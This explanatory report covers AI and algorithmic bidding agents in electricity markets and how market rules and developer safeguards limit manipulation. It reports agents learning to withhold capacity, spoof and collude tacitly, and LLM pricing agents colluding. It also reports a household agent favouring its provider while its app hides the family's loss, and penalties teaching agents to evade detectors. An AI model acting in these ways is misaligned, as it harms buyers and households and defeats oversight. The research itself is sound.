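Homes that cannot shift their electricity use can still gain if other people's flexibility makes the grid cheaper to run. Perera and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they gave some agents an extra reward for taking turns. Homes without such an agent sometimes benefited more than homes with one, because the agents shifted their own homes' use to other times. False savings don't reduce demand when the grid needs it, so they bring no such benefit.

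A battery owner can also lose money if the agent puts its provider's interests first. In an invented example, a family's battery holds 5 kWh one evening, which would save them £1.50 if they used it at home. The agent instead sells the energy for £2.50, of which the provider keeps £1.50 and the family gets £1. This leaves the family 50p worse off. The app hides the loss without stating anything false, because it reports that the battery earned the family £1 and leaves them to work out what the energy would have saved at home.

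### What automated bidding saves

Automated bidding also saves money, partly by making better use of storage. Suppose a battery offers 10 MW at €25 in the hour when Firm A offers only 60 MW. The operator no longer needs the €60 rival, so the price falls back to €30 and buyers save €3,300. Firm A could withhold one more megawatt and bring the price back to €60, so the saving depends on how much storage there is.

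Modo Energy, which sells data to the battery industry, estimates that batteries have saved British consumers £188 million since December 2024. The figure measures the effect of batteries, not of their software, but large batteries can hardly compete without bidding software, so some of the savings are due to automation. An earlier Modo estimate of £23 million covered a shorter period and only the Balancing Mechanism. The new one also counts the lower wholesale prices that result when batteries replace gas plants. Much of the gain from lower prices is a transfer, like the €2,800 in A's hour, but this time from generators to buyers.

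Automation also makes it easier for small participants to enter a market. In National Grid's local market for its networks in parts of England and Wales, the number of household devices rose from 162,650 to 309,180 in a year. The number of companies offering flexibility rose from 13 to 43, according to National Grid's *Distribution Flexibility Services Procurement Report 2025/26*. National Grid called on them more than 110,000 times for a total of 6.5 GWh, an average of about 59 kWh each time. National Grid does not credit automation for the growth, but nobody could profitably arrange so many small trades by telephone. In April 2026, NESO also reduced the minimum offer in the Demand Flexibility Service to 0.1 MW, which opened it to smaller groups of homes.

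The possible savings are much larger. Britain turned off wind farms that could have produced about 8.3 TWh in 2024, which cost consumers £390–400 million. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that AI could use some of this power by moving car charging and heating to windy hours, according to Climate Action's *AI Emerges as Key Tool for Managing Britain's Clean-Power Transition* (2026). Resolution Foundation's *Flex appeal* (2025) cites estimates that flexible demand could cut electricity system costs by up to £18 billion a year by 2040. Much of that saving would come from industry, so household agents could account for only part of it.

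## Which market rules make honest bidding pay?

A market can make honesty profitable by paying each participant an amount that it cannot inflate through its own report. Economists call a set of rules a truthful mechanism if each participant does best by reporting its real costs or values. Such rules exist, and an agent could learn from its own profits that honest reporting earns it the most under them. But these rules can cost buyers more than dishonesty does, so most electricity markets use cheaper measures that agents can partly evade.

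### Paying sellers for the cost they save

The best-known truthful mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. The operator still accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, but it pays each seller the amount by which that seller's participation reduces the total cost of the other sellers' accepted offers.

In the four-plant hour, buyers need 110 MWh. Without Firm A, the operator would take 40 MWh at €30, 40 at €60 and 30 at €100, for a total of €6,600. With A supplying 80 MWh, it takes only 30 MWh from the €30 rival, for €900. It pays A the difference, €5,700. Running the plant costs A €1,600, so its profit is €4,100.

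If A hides 20 MW, the rivals supply 50 MWh for €1,800, so A's payment falls to €4,800. After running costs of €1,200, its profit is €3,600. Overstating its cost doesn't help either. If A offers all 80 MW at €50, the operator uses the whole €30 plant first and takes only 70 MWh from A, so A's profit is €4,000.

A's profit is always €6,600 minus the combined cost of A's own output and the rivals' accepted offers. A can't change the €6,600, which depends only on the rivals' offers, so it earns most when the operator finds the cheapest way to meet demand. The operator needs A's real cost and capacity to do that. A Q-learning agent would end up with a higher entry for 80 MW than for 60 MW, the reverse of what it learned in the ordinary auction.

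| | One price, all honest | One price, A hides 20 MW | VCG, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the plants | €2,500 | €3,000 | €2,500 |
| Firm A's profit | €800 | €2,400 | €4,100 |
| Profit of the €30 rival | €0 | €1,200 | €900 |
| Buyers pay | €3,300 | €6,600 | €7,500 |

Honest bidding saves €500 of fuel, but buyers pay €900 more than when A cheated. *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) constructs other markets in which VCG costs far more than even the worst equilibrium of uniform pricing, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of producers. A fixed annual charge on A could return some of the money to buyers without changing A's incentive to bid honestly, but A would close if the regulator set the charge too high.

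VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the €100 plant, which isn't running, raises its offer to €200. Meeting demand without A would now cost €9,600, so A's payment rises by €3,000 to €8,700. The idle plant loses nothing, and A can share the gain with it. In the uniform-price auction, the higher offer would have had no effect. The two plants might not need an agreement. An agent that bids only for the idle plant earns nothing at either price, so it has no reason to bid honestly. Software that bids for both plants has a reason to raise the idle plant's offer.

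The formula also requires that the other sellers can meet demand on their own. If buyers needed 130 MWh, the three rivals couldn't supply it all, and the operator would have to put a price on a power cut before it could calculate A's payment. Problems like these help explain why auctioneers often choose uniform or pay-as-bid pricing instead. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) notes this preference in auctions for electricity reserves and government debt.

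### What a two-sided market has to give up

Local energy markets have a harder problem, because buyers as well as sellers have private information. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem about a single buyer and a single seller who can't be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. No set of rules can do all of the following at once:

- make honesty the best choice for both
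- leave both free to walk away
- run without outside money
- complete every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost

Under VCG, the solar household with a cost of 15 cents would receive the neighbour's value, 17 cents, and the neighbour would pay the household's cost, 15 cents. Somebody else would have to cover the 2-cent difference. If costs and values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20 cents, this subsidy averages 1.67 cents for every pair that meets, including the pairs that don't trade.

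The auction described earlier, which sets the price halfway between bid and ask, needs no subsidy, but it doesn't make honest bidding worthwhile, and about 16% of the possible gains are lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that with these costs and values, no voluntary, unsubsidised auction can achieve larger gains on average. A neighbourhood market with some overstatement may therefore be close to the best available.

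Another answer is to give up a few trades. The economist Preston McAfee published a version of this approach, called trade reduction, in 1992. In an invented example, four buyers and four sellers each want to trade 1 kWh. The auction ranks buyers from highest to lowest value and sellers from lowest to highest cost.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
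| 2 | 18 cents | 12 cents |
| 3 | 16 cents | 15 cents |
| 4 | 14 cents | 19 cents |

Three pairs could trade profitably. The auction first tries 16.5 cents, the price halfway between the fourth pair's figures. All three pairs would trade at that price if the third buyer and the third seller could both accept it. The third buyer can't, so the auction cancels the third pair's trade. The two remaining buyers pay 16 cents, the two remaining sellers receive 15, and the organiser keeps the difference.

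No trader can gain by lying. The seller with a cost of 12 receives 15 whether it asks 12 or 14, and loses the sale if it asks more than 15. The seller with a cost of 15 could make a sale by asking 11, but it would receive only 12, which is less than its cost. The cancelled trade was worth 1 cent out of a possible 17. In a large market the loss is usually tiny, but where a full power line leaves one buyer and one seller, the rule would cancel the only possible trade.

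Wang, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Energy Trading in the Smart Grid*, adapted trade reduction for owners of batteries and electric cars. Their auction excludes the last profitable buyer and seller and lets everyone else trade at the price halfway between the excluded pair's bid and ask, 15.5 cents in the example. The organiser keeps nothing, but honest bidding is no longer always the best choice. If the second seller's cost were 14.5 cents instead of 12, the excluded seller could ask 14, take the second seller's place and sell at 15.25, making a profit of a quarter of a cent.

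A bigger weakness is that sellers in this design choose how much energy to offer, and their choices affect the price, so they can state an honest price per kilowatt-hour and still withhold energy. VCG removes the incentive to withhold because hiding capacity lowers the payment a seller receives, but trade reduction on prices alone does not.

In a large local market, truthful rules may do more harm than good. *Multi-Agent Learning in Double-side Auctions for Peer-to-peer Energy Trading* (Zhao and Liu, 2020) simulated 2,000 buyers and 2,000 sellers who learned their prices by trial and error over 300 days. A uniform-price auction ended with more trade, and more benefit to the traders, than a trade-reduction auction or one in which buyers paid their bids and sellers received their asks. With so many traders, hardly anyone can move the price, so there is little reason to bid dishonestly. The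 comparison is slightly unfair to the other two designs because it leaves out the money that their organiser keeps and could hand back.

### How the auction format changes what agents learn

These results assume that agents find their best bids. Learning agents don't always do so, and the format can affect where they end up. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two Q-learning agents bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, in steps of 0.05. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the agents learned to bid 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24. (These agents were buying, so low bids correspond to high asks by generators.)

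The difference arises after an agent experiments with a new bid. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 and one tries 0.35. It now wins every time, so the other tries different bids until both settle on 0.35. Each then wins half the auctions, as before, but pays more. Each still has a better result recorded in its table for 0.30, so it drifts back to that bid. In a first-price auction, the winner also gains by bidding as little above its rival as possible, which keeps pulling bids down. Second-price auctions lack this downward pressure because the winner pays the same whatever it bids.

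Banchio and Skrzypacz call the low bids tacit collusion, but their agents had no memory of past auctions and couldn't deliberately punish anyone. Too little exploration doesn't fully explain the result either, since bids stayed low over 100 million auctions in which the agents never stopped exploring. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment with different initial values in the agents' tables and found that the low bids depended on those values.

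*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) compared several kinds of bidding software. The auction format made almost no difference when bidders used Q-learning and had fixed values. Second-price auctions brought in more revenue with more advanced learners that take account of the current situation, while first-price auctions brought in more with programs that spread a fixed advertising budget over many auctions. The number of bidders consistently mattered, changing revenue by 11% to 12% in the Q-learning experiments and by about 29% in one experiment with advanced learners. A market designer would therefore need to know which software participants use before choosing a format to suit it, and participants can change their software afterwards.

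The second-price experiment supports truthful payments but provides little evidence about uniform prices in electricity auctions, even though both let a seller receive more than it asked for. A second-price auction for one item is a VCG auction, in which the winner can't affect what it pays. In a uniform-price power auction, the last accepted seller sets its own price, and a large seller can choose which plant comes last.

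The usual alternative for power is pay-as-bid, where each accepted seller receives its own offer. In the four-plant hour, A would earn nothing by offering at cost. If its rivals still offered at cost, A would do best by offering just under €60, selling 70 MWh and earning about €2,800. Buyers would pay about €5,400, less than under withholding. But the €30 rival would soon raise its offer to nearly €60 too, and most of the saving would disappear. The European Commission makes this argument for keeping uniform prices. With both offers near €60, each firm would have a reason to undercut the other slightly, so the offers would never settle.

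Caragiannis and colleagues nevertheless found an advantage for pay-as-bid. They proved that its highest equilibrium price never exceeds the highest under uniform pricing, and in their simulations learning producers charged less on average under pay-as-bid. The proof applies only to a single auction, so it doesn't cover agents that punish each other over time. AEMC's staff worry about such behaviour, citing a 1962 argument that paying each seller its own bid gives competitors more reason to collude, because each needs to know what the others will ask.

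Even without collusion, pay-as-bid can put an expensive plant ahead of a cheap one when sellers bid their guess of the market price instead of their costs and guess wrong. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025) adds that the format can favour firms that predict the market better, which probably means the ones with the best software.

*Reinforcement Learning-Driven Local Transactive Energy Market for Distributed Energy Resources* (Zhang, 2023), a University of Alberta thesis, tested market formats for local energy trading. Two buyers and two sellers used Q-learning to choose among 100 prices between 7 and 14 cents. Zhang wanted prices to be high when power was scarce, low when it was plentiful, and near the middle when supply matched demand.

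| Rule | Power scarce or plentiful | Supply equals demand |
|---|---|---|
| Price halfway between bid and ask | Prices as hoped | Bids and asks move to opposite ends of the range |
| Trade only if bid and ask are identical | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Buyer pays its bid, seller receives its ask | Prices as hoped | Prices settle near the middle |

Zhang concluded that learning agents need a market that is truthful and lets the organiser keep a surplus, and chose the last rule. But that rule isn't truthful in the usual sense. A seller that receives exactly what it asks makes no profit if it asks its real minimum, so it has an incentive to ask more. The rule does make extreme bids expensive. A buyer that bids 14 cents to be sure of a trade pays the full 14 under this rule, but only 10.5 under the halfway rule if the seller asks 7.

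Zhang also treats the failure of the identical-price rule as empirical proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The thesis's other explanation, that agents with 100 possible prices matched too rarely to learn anything, is more convincing. The experiment is still useful to anyone designing a neighbourhood market, because it shows that a rule which suits human traders may give learning agents too little feedback, or the wrong kind.

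### Baselines that are harder to inflate

In demand response, the agent misstates a quantity instead of a price. The hypothetical household receives £3 for each measured kWh of savings. Raising its baseline from 2 to 3 kWh costs £2.50 with a heat pump and 25p with a battery.

The operator could ask each home to state its normal use in advance, call only some of the homes, and fine the others for using less than they stated. Suppose it calls one home in ten at random. A home that normally uses 2 kWh but reports 3 kWh gains £3 when the operator calls it, which averages 30p an evening. On the other evenings it pays a fine on the missing 1 kWh, so a fine above about 33p per kWh makes the false report unprofitable.

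But the home can avoid the fine by actually using 3 kWh whenever the operator doesn't call it. Wasting the extra 1 kWh as heat costs 25p, and passing it through a battery costs 2.5p. Averaged over all evenings, wasting it costs 22.5p and using the battery costs 2.25p. Both are less than the 30p gain, so a larger fine wouldn't deter the home. To deter it, the operator would have to call it less than 8% of the time if it has only a heat pump, and less than 1% if it has a battery. The fine also penalises honest homes whose electricity use varies. A home that uses 1.5 kWh on some evenings and 2.5 kWh on others, and truthfully reports an average of 2 kWh, would pay a fine about half the time.

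Random timing also makes inflation more expensive. If an event could fall in any of four evening hours, the home would have to raise all four baselines to guarantee the same £3. That would cost £10 with a heat pump, making inflation unprofitable, but only £1 with a large battery, leaving it still profitable. The operator can't choose the hour freely, because it needs help when the grid is short of power, and anyone can predict that this will often be around seven on a cold weekday.

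Measuring savings against a control group instead of past consumption means nobody gains by running the heating harder beforehand. Suppose 1,000 homes sign up and the operator asks a random 500 to cut their use. If those homes use 1 kWh on average and the other 500 use 2 kWh, the saving is about 1 kWh per home. The operator loses the savings the control homes could have made, and the method works only for large groups. If individual homes typically differ from the average by 1 kWh, the error in the measured saving is about 0.06 kWh with 500 homes on each side and 0.45 kWh with ten on each side.

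A company that controls both groups could still cheat. It could charge batteries in the 500 control homes during the event, so that they appear to use 3 kWh normally. This would double the measured saving and earn the company another £1,500, at a cost of about £12.50 in battery losses. To prevent this, the operator would need control homes from outside the company that are similar enough for a fair comparison.

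Some network companies use fixed reference values, which customers can exploit in a different way. For example, a family could register a car charger it rarely uses and collect payments for leaving it off.

A tariff needs no baseline. If electricity costs £3.25 per kWh in the critical hour instead of 25p, a home that cuts its use by 1 kWh saves an extra £3, the same amount it would have earned from the operator. The supplier needs only the meter reading, and extra use on earlier evenings just makes the bill bigger. The difficulty is that a family that has to cook at that hour would pay £6.50 for 2 kWh instead of 50p.

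The supplier could soften this by selling each home a fixed amount, say 2 kWh, at the ordinary price and buying back whatever the home doesn't use at £3.25 per kWh. The family would pay 50p as before, and a home that used only 1 kWh would receive £3.25 for the 1 kWh it didn't use. But if homes could choose the fixed amount, every agent would ask for more than it needed, so the supplier would have to base it on something the home can't influence, such as the size of its connection. This would benefit people who have large connections but use little electricity.

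### What to publish and what to keep private

AEMC staff list four features that make a market prone to collusion, and find all of them in Australia's National Electricity Market: the product is identical whoever makes it; a few large firms dominate, and newcomers face high costs; buyers hardly respond to prices; and competitors bid against each other often and can see a lot of what the others do. In 2021 the market moved from half-hour to five-minute settlement, which raised the number of rounds from 48 to 288 a day. The operator publishes forecasts and data on network limits every five minutes, and commercial software can combine these to show a trader roughly what its competitors are due to produce for the rest of the day.

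The staff are particularly concerned about small, coordinated changes. If each generator moved a little of its capacity into a higher price band, the market price could rise for everyone. A generator whose competitors didn't follow would lose only a few sales, and because the risk is small, an agent could try this often. The staff suggest, for example, publishing past bids later and releasing network limits only where a line is full.

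A delay works by weakening the punishment for undercutting. In the earlier example with two generators, undercutting earned an extra €500 an hour until the other generator responded, and the response then cost the undercutter €1,200. If the other generator took three hours to notice, the undercutter would gain €1,500 first, more than it would later lose. With only two sellers, though, the other would notice at once because its own sales would collapse. Language-model agents have also learned from their own sales alone that high prices were profitable. Secrecy therefore helps more where there are many sellers and no single one loses many sales to an undercutter.

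Some kinds of disclosure make agents compete harder. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told agents in a first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won, the agents could calculate what every other bid would have earned. An agent bidding 0.35 stopped rating 0.30 as the better bid, because it could calculate that 0.30 would now lose. Bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched its advertising auctions to first-price in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory could use the same information to coordinate.

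Withholding data also protects wrongdoers. Ofgem found InterGen's false notices after another market participant became suspicious, and the study of shared battery software in Australia relied on individual bids. A market could give regulators everything immediately and publish individual bids after some months, with traders seeing only prices and their own results in the meantime. Outsiders would then discover abuse later, and buyers would keep paying for it until then. Large companies would also keep an advantage, because a firm with plants all over the country can infer more from its own results than a newcomer with one battery.

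Households have better reasons for secrecy than generators do, because half-hourly meter readings can show when a home is empty or when somebody gets up at night. One way to protect their privacy is to add random noise to each report. If 10,000 homes use 2 kWh each and every report is typically wrong by 1 kWh in either direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 100 kWh in 20,000. That is accurate enough for a forecast, but the individual reports are too inaccurate to base payments on, since an error of 1 kWh would be worth £3.

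Noise can also hide a deliberate misreport. *Privacy Impact on Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market* (Shilov, Le Cadre and Busic, 2021) models a market in which participants may add noise to their reported needs and also shift the figure by a limited amount. In a simulation with 13 participants, some reduced their costs by shifting their reports. Those that could adjust their consumption most cheaply gained the most, and some of the least flexible paid more.

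The operator in this market knows the total error but not who caused it, so it splits the cost equally. A participant whose false report costs the market €13 pays €1 of that. A tighter limit on how far anyone may shift a report reduces both the damage and the privacy. Shilov and colleagues found that the price stays correct on average if the participants' shifts cancel out, but someone would have to coordinate the shifts.

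An auction can also be designed to need less private information. In *Transactive Energy Auction with Hidden User Information in Microgrid* (Faqiry and Das, 2016), a local controller proposes quantities and homes answer with the money they would pay or the price they would accept, repeating this until the quantities stop changing. The controller never learns how much power a home could generate or why it values power as it does. If each extra unit is worth less to a home than the one before, the process finds the most valuable allocation. Faqiry and Das argue that sellers won't overstate their prices because they would lose the sale. As with the four plants, this holds only for sellers the controller can replace.

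### Limits on what a powerful seller can gain

An offer cap is the simplest limit. AEMC's staff point out that it makes collusion less rewarding by ruling out the highest prices. But a cap for the whole market has to be high enough for the most expensive plant that buyers might need. In the four-plant hour, the cap would have to be at least €100, so it wouldn't stop A from raising the price to €60 by withholding. A cap of €50 would stop A from getting €60, but if A then withheld 20 MW, the €60 plant would stay off and some buyers would have no power.

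A cap can even help sellers coordinate by giving them an obvious price to aim for. The staff cite a 2003 study in which American credit card companies tended to move their rates towards legal ceilings that were well above the competitive level. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested the equivalent for buyers, a minimum bid of 0.20. It removed the lowest bids in the first-price auction, but the agents' bids were still far from competitive.

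Operators can instead cap the offers of particular sellers when competition is weak. The basic test is whether the market could meet demand without the seller. In the example, A's rivals have 120 MW and buyers need 110 MW, so A passes, although it can double the price. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, uses a stricter test that removes the seller and the two largest other sellers. Only 40 MW would then remain, so A would fail. Each of its rivals would fail too, including those with no chance of moving the price, and the operator would have to check the costs of all four sellers.

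Checking is hardest for batteries. If the operator capped the battery's offer in the earlier example at the €15 its owner had paid for charging, the battery would sell at three o'clock and be empty at seven, when buyers needed it most. If the operator accepted the owner's price forecast as the battery's cost, the owner could forecast a higher price.

A price limit doesn't stop a seller from hiding capacity either. Operators therefore need to combine it with a duty to offer all working capacity, but A can still evade that duty by reporting a fault. The operator then has to send an engineer to check, or fine A heavily whenever it finds a false report.

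Under deviation penalties, sellers pay when they produce more or less than they announced. This discourages them from overstating volumes, but a badly chosen penalty gives them a new reason to misreport. Suppose a wind farm's output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 MWh, and it pays €20 for each MWh of shortfall and €5 for each MWh of surplus. Announcing 20 MWh minimises its expected penalty, although its honest forecast is the average, 50 MWh. If the two penalties are equal, announcing 50 MWh is cheapest. Even then, the farm pays for honest forecasting errors, which is harder on a small owner with one site than on a large company whose errors partly cancel across sites.

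Such penalties would not apply to either the station that falsely said it would be off or the northern gas plant that sold power the line couldn't carry, because both followed their final instructions exactly.

Contracts that fix a price in advance weaken the motive to push up the auction price. Suppose A has already sold 70 MWh at €30. If it withholds 20 MW and the price rises to €60, it earns €2,400 in the auction as before but has to pay the €30 difference on 70 MWh, or €2,100. That leaves €300, less than the €800 it would earn by bidding honestly. AEMC's staff expect this protection to fade as high auction prices feed into new contracts. A patient owner might therefore accept a loss this year to get higher contract prices later, and so might an agent that gives enough weight to later rewards.

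Flexible buyers and new plants reduce the profit from withholding. A's best strategy was to offer 69 MW and earn €2,760 at a price of €60. For each extra megawatt available below €60, whether from a battery, a new plant or a buyer who switches off, A must withhold one more megawatt to keep the price there, which costs it €40. If 10 MW of buyers stopped buying above €35, A would still earn €2,360 by withholding. With 45 MW of such buyers, about two fifths of demand, A would earn more by letting the price settle at €35. Responsive demand is therefore a strong remedy only in large amounts. If the operator creates it by paying for reductions, agents can again inflate their baselines.

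AEMC's staff think the most effective protection against algorithmic collusion is to make markets more competitive. Experiments with learning agents partly support this view. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a bidder that chose its bids at random, the two learners in the first-price auction raised their bids to around 0.60 or 0.65, above the most profitable bid of 0.50. Adding a third learning bidder also made low bids less common, but low bids returned when the agents gave more weight to later rewards.

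New competitors arrive slowly, however. In Australia, a project can take more than three years from first plans to generating power, and suitable land near transmission lines is scarce. New competitors may also not be very independent, because established power companies own or control many of the new batteries, according to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*. Even a battery with a new owner may add little competition if it uses the same bidding software as its neighbours, so a regulator that counts only owners can overestimate the number of competitors.

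## Can the agents themselves be built not to deceive?

Developers can build an agent that avoids a particular trick if they can measure the trick or block the actions it requires. The experiments so far give little reason to expect such an agent to avoid tricks its developers did not foresee. The table shows the main choices, using Firm A from the four-plant hour as the example.

| Developer's choice | Example for Firm A's agent | What the agent can still do |
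|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | It loses reward for each megawatt it holds back | Anything the measure misses |
| Hard limit on bids | It cannot offer above €22 | Report a false fault |
| Bids tied to metered or audited data | Plant sensors supply the capacity figure | Ask too high a price |
| Restricted inputs or memory | It sees no data about its rivals | Withhold, which pays whatever rivals do |
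| Instructions or training for honesty | It must not report a false fault | Withhold without saying anything false |

### A penalty for misreporting

The developer can subtract a penalty from the profit that the agent learns from:

reward = profit − λ × measured misreport

The penalty for each unit of misreporting is λ (lambda). It deters a misreport only if λ times the measured misreport is greater than the extra profit it brings.

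Firm A earns €800 by offering all 80 MW and €2,400 by offering 60. If the penalty is λ for each megawatt held back, λ has to be above 1,600 / 20 = €80 to deter the firm's agent. At €100, the agent's table entry for 60 MW would settle at €400, and the agent would go back to offering 80. But an agent that can vary its offer in finer steps would hold back only 11 MW and earn €2,760 before the penalty. After the €1,100 penalty, it would still have €1,660, about twice the honest profit. To deter this agent, λ would have to be above €178.

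No value of λ helps if the measure doesn't detect the misreport. The agent could offer all 80 MW but ask €90 for the last 20, which raises the market price just as much. A measure that counts only the megawatts on offer would be zero, so the agent would keep the whole €2,400 and the penalty would have trained it to withhold in a less obvious way.

A very high λ also harms honest participants, because real measures sometimes flag honest behaviour. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) analyses a market rule that penalises households' reports of their demand. A stronger penalty lowers the limit on what a household can gain by misreporting, but proportionally raises the limit on what an honest household may have to pay.

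The penalty has to reach the agent while it is still learning, and a fine two years later comes too late. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) proposes household trading agents that bid in an approximate version of the VCG auction. The market software looks for misreports too large to be sensor noise and fines the agent immediately, so the agent's reward reflects both the profit from misreporting and the fine. Smaller misreports would presumably still be profitable.

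### How a trader learned not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a profit-seeking agent would learn to spoof, which means misleading others with orders it intends to cancel, and whether training could prevent it. The test used a simulated stock market with 1,000 simple traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the orders waiting to be filled.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program that used false buy orders to raise the price of shares it already held. Byrd then trained a neural network to detect spoofing, using records of the program's trading and everyone else's. The network gave each sequence of 20 consecutive actions by one trader a score from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). In about 520,000 new sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences.

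Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learning agent. The agent could buy at once, place a buy order below the market price, renew or cancel its orders, sell, or wait. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. No single action was manipulative and the reward did not favour spoofing, but the agent learned to spoof, with an average detector score of 0.755. Most of its profit came from the fast traders. This is better evidence of emergent manipulation than the experiments that rewarded rapid trading. But Byrd had checked beforehand that the agent could profit by spoofing with these actions, so the result doesn't show how often the same opportunity exists in real markets.

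The detector entered the training in two ways. In the first, called reward shaping, it reduced the reward for a profitable trade:

new reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 therefore counted as only $100. In the second, called action reranking, the detector scored each possible next action together with the agent's previous 19. A higher score made the agent less likely to choose that action.

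Byrd also tested an agent that could only buy or sell immediately, or wait. It had no orders to cancel, so it could not spoof.

| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 |
| Unable to place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 |

Rough arithmetic helps explain why reward shaping worked. After the reduction, spoofing was worth about 61,764 × 0.245 = $15,100 a day to the agent, compared with about 19,987 × 0.928 = $18,500 for the strategy it settled on. If the only alternative had been the $405 strategy, spoofing would still have been more profitable, even though the detector was almost never wrong.

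Byrd concluded that the two guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but that may be too generous. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof. The fast traders, the usual victims of spoofing, still lost about $85,000 on average when trading alongside the guided agents, compared with about $1,800 alongside the agent that could not spoof. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score and that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. The detector was trained on variations of a single program, so part of the remaining profit may have come from kinds of manipulation that were not in its training data.

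### Blocking actions and information

The agent that could not leave orders waiting was the only learner unable to spoof, but it earned less than 1% of what the unrestrained agent did. Honest traders also place and cancel orders, so banning this is an expensive safeguard. Limits on electricity bids can be narrower, such as a maximum margin over the plant's running cost. Hard limits are already familiar in financial trading, where compliance rules call for risk limits on orders and a switch that shuts the agent down (*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, 2026).

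How the developer builds in the limit affects what the agent learns. Suppose Firm A's agent proposes €90 and a filter lowers the offer to €50 before sending it. The sale earns money at €50, but the agent credits the result to €90 and wrongly learns that €90 is profitable. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids* (2026) argues that this mismatch is worse in electricity than in fields such as robotics, because a bid must satisfy several conditions at once, such as each price band being priced at least as high as the one before. An agent that can choose only among permitted bids avoids the problem.

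Developers could also take some figures out of the agent's control. Plant sensors could supply the figure for available capacity, and only an engineer could be allowed to report a fault. A battery's costs depend on a price forecast, so the developer could have a separate program make the forecast and reward that program only for accuracy. The bidding agent could then not defend a €90 offer with a forecast it had made up. It could still bid above the forecast unless a hard limit prevented that.

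Restricting what an agent knows can remove its incentive to deceive. The home battery inflated its baseline because its optimiser contained the baseline formula. If the developer replaces the formula with a fixed number, the optimiser counts ten evenings of extra charging only as a cost and stops scheduling them. This works without a detector, but a learning agent that receives the real payments could still discover by experiment that extra charging raises them.

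Hiding competitors' prices from agents works less reliably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on a DeepSeek model kept prices 22% above the competitive level. When only one of them could see the other's past prices, the figure fell to 7%. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 57% to 42%. Telling both agents to care only about immediate profit brought DeepSeek's prices down to roughly the competitive level. Neither measure would have stopped Firm A's agent, which learned to withhold even though it had no data about its rivals and gave no weight to later hours.

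### Telling the agent to compete

A language-model agent can also be told not to collude, and several 2026 studies tested such instructions in simulated markets where sellers see each other's prices. None covers electricity, and the results vary by model. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. A similar instruction backfired in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026). A small DeepSeek model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90, and to $2.07 when the prompt included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel. The competitive price was $1.47. But the sellers' profits fell, so the model was probably confused by the instruction rather than evading it. The newer GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

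Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with a financial penalty, using an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Agents that ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.57 without any intervention. A warning that the market was monitored lowered this to 0.24. The penalty lowered it to 0.08. Garra calculated it as

observed profit = profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

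The agents saw only the reduced profit, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The formula used the exact competitive price, which is known in a simulation but not in a real power market. When Riemer and colleagues had a copy of the sellers' model set the fines instead, a similar index based on profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39.

Ordinary business advice had a larger effect than Garra's warning. With no penalty or warning, agents scored −0.17 when their prompt encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Garra ran each condition only seven times, so these figures are approximate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a similar hint reduced GPT-5's most collusive rounds but left its prices above the competitive level.

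An agent can be honest without competing, however. Lotfi and colleagues did not instruct their energy agents to be honest, but doing so would probably not have stopped the price from climbing, because the sellers told no lies. Firm A's agent could likewise obey an order never to make a false statement and still ask €90 for its last 20 MW. An honesty instruction is more relevant to outage notices and to negotiations, where agents have invented competing quotes.

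Developers can also alter the model itself. Riemer and colleagues replayed earlier games to find the moments that most raised or lowered later profits. They calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between these two kinds of moments, then added it in the direction of competition whenever the model generated text. The average price fell to $1.49, almost the competitive level. The method also worked with three sellers and with larger models from another family, but it worked less well when only some of the sellers were modified.

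### When a penalty teaches concealment

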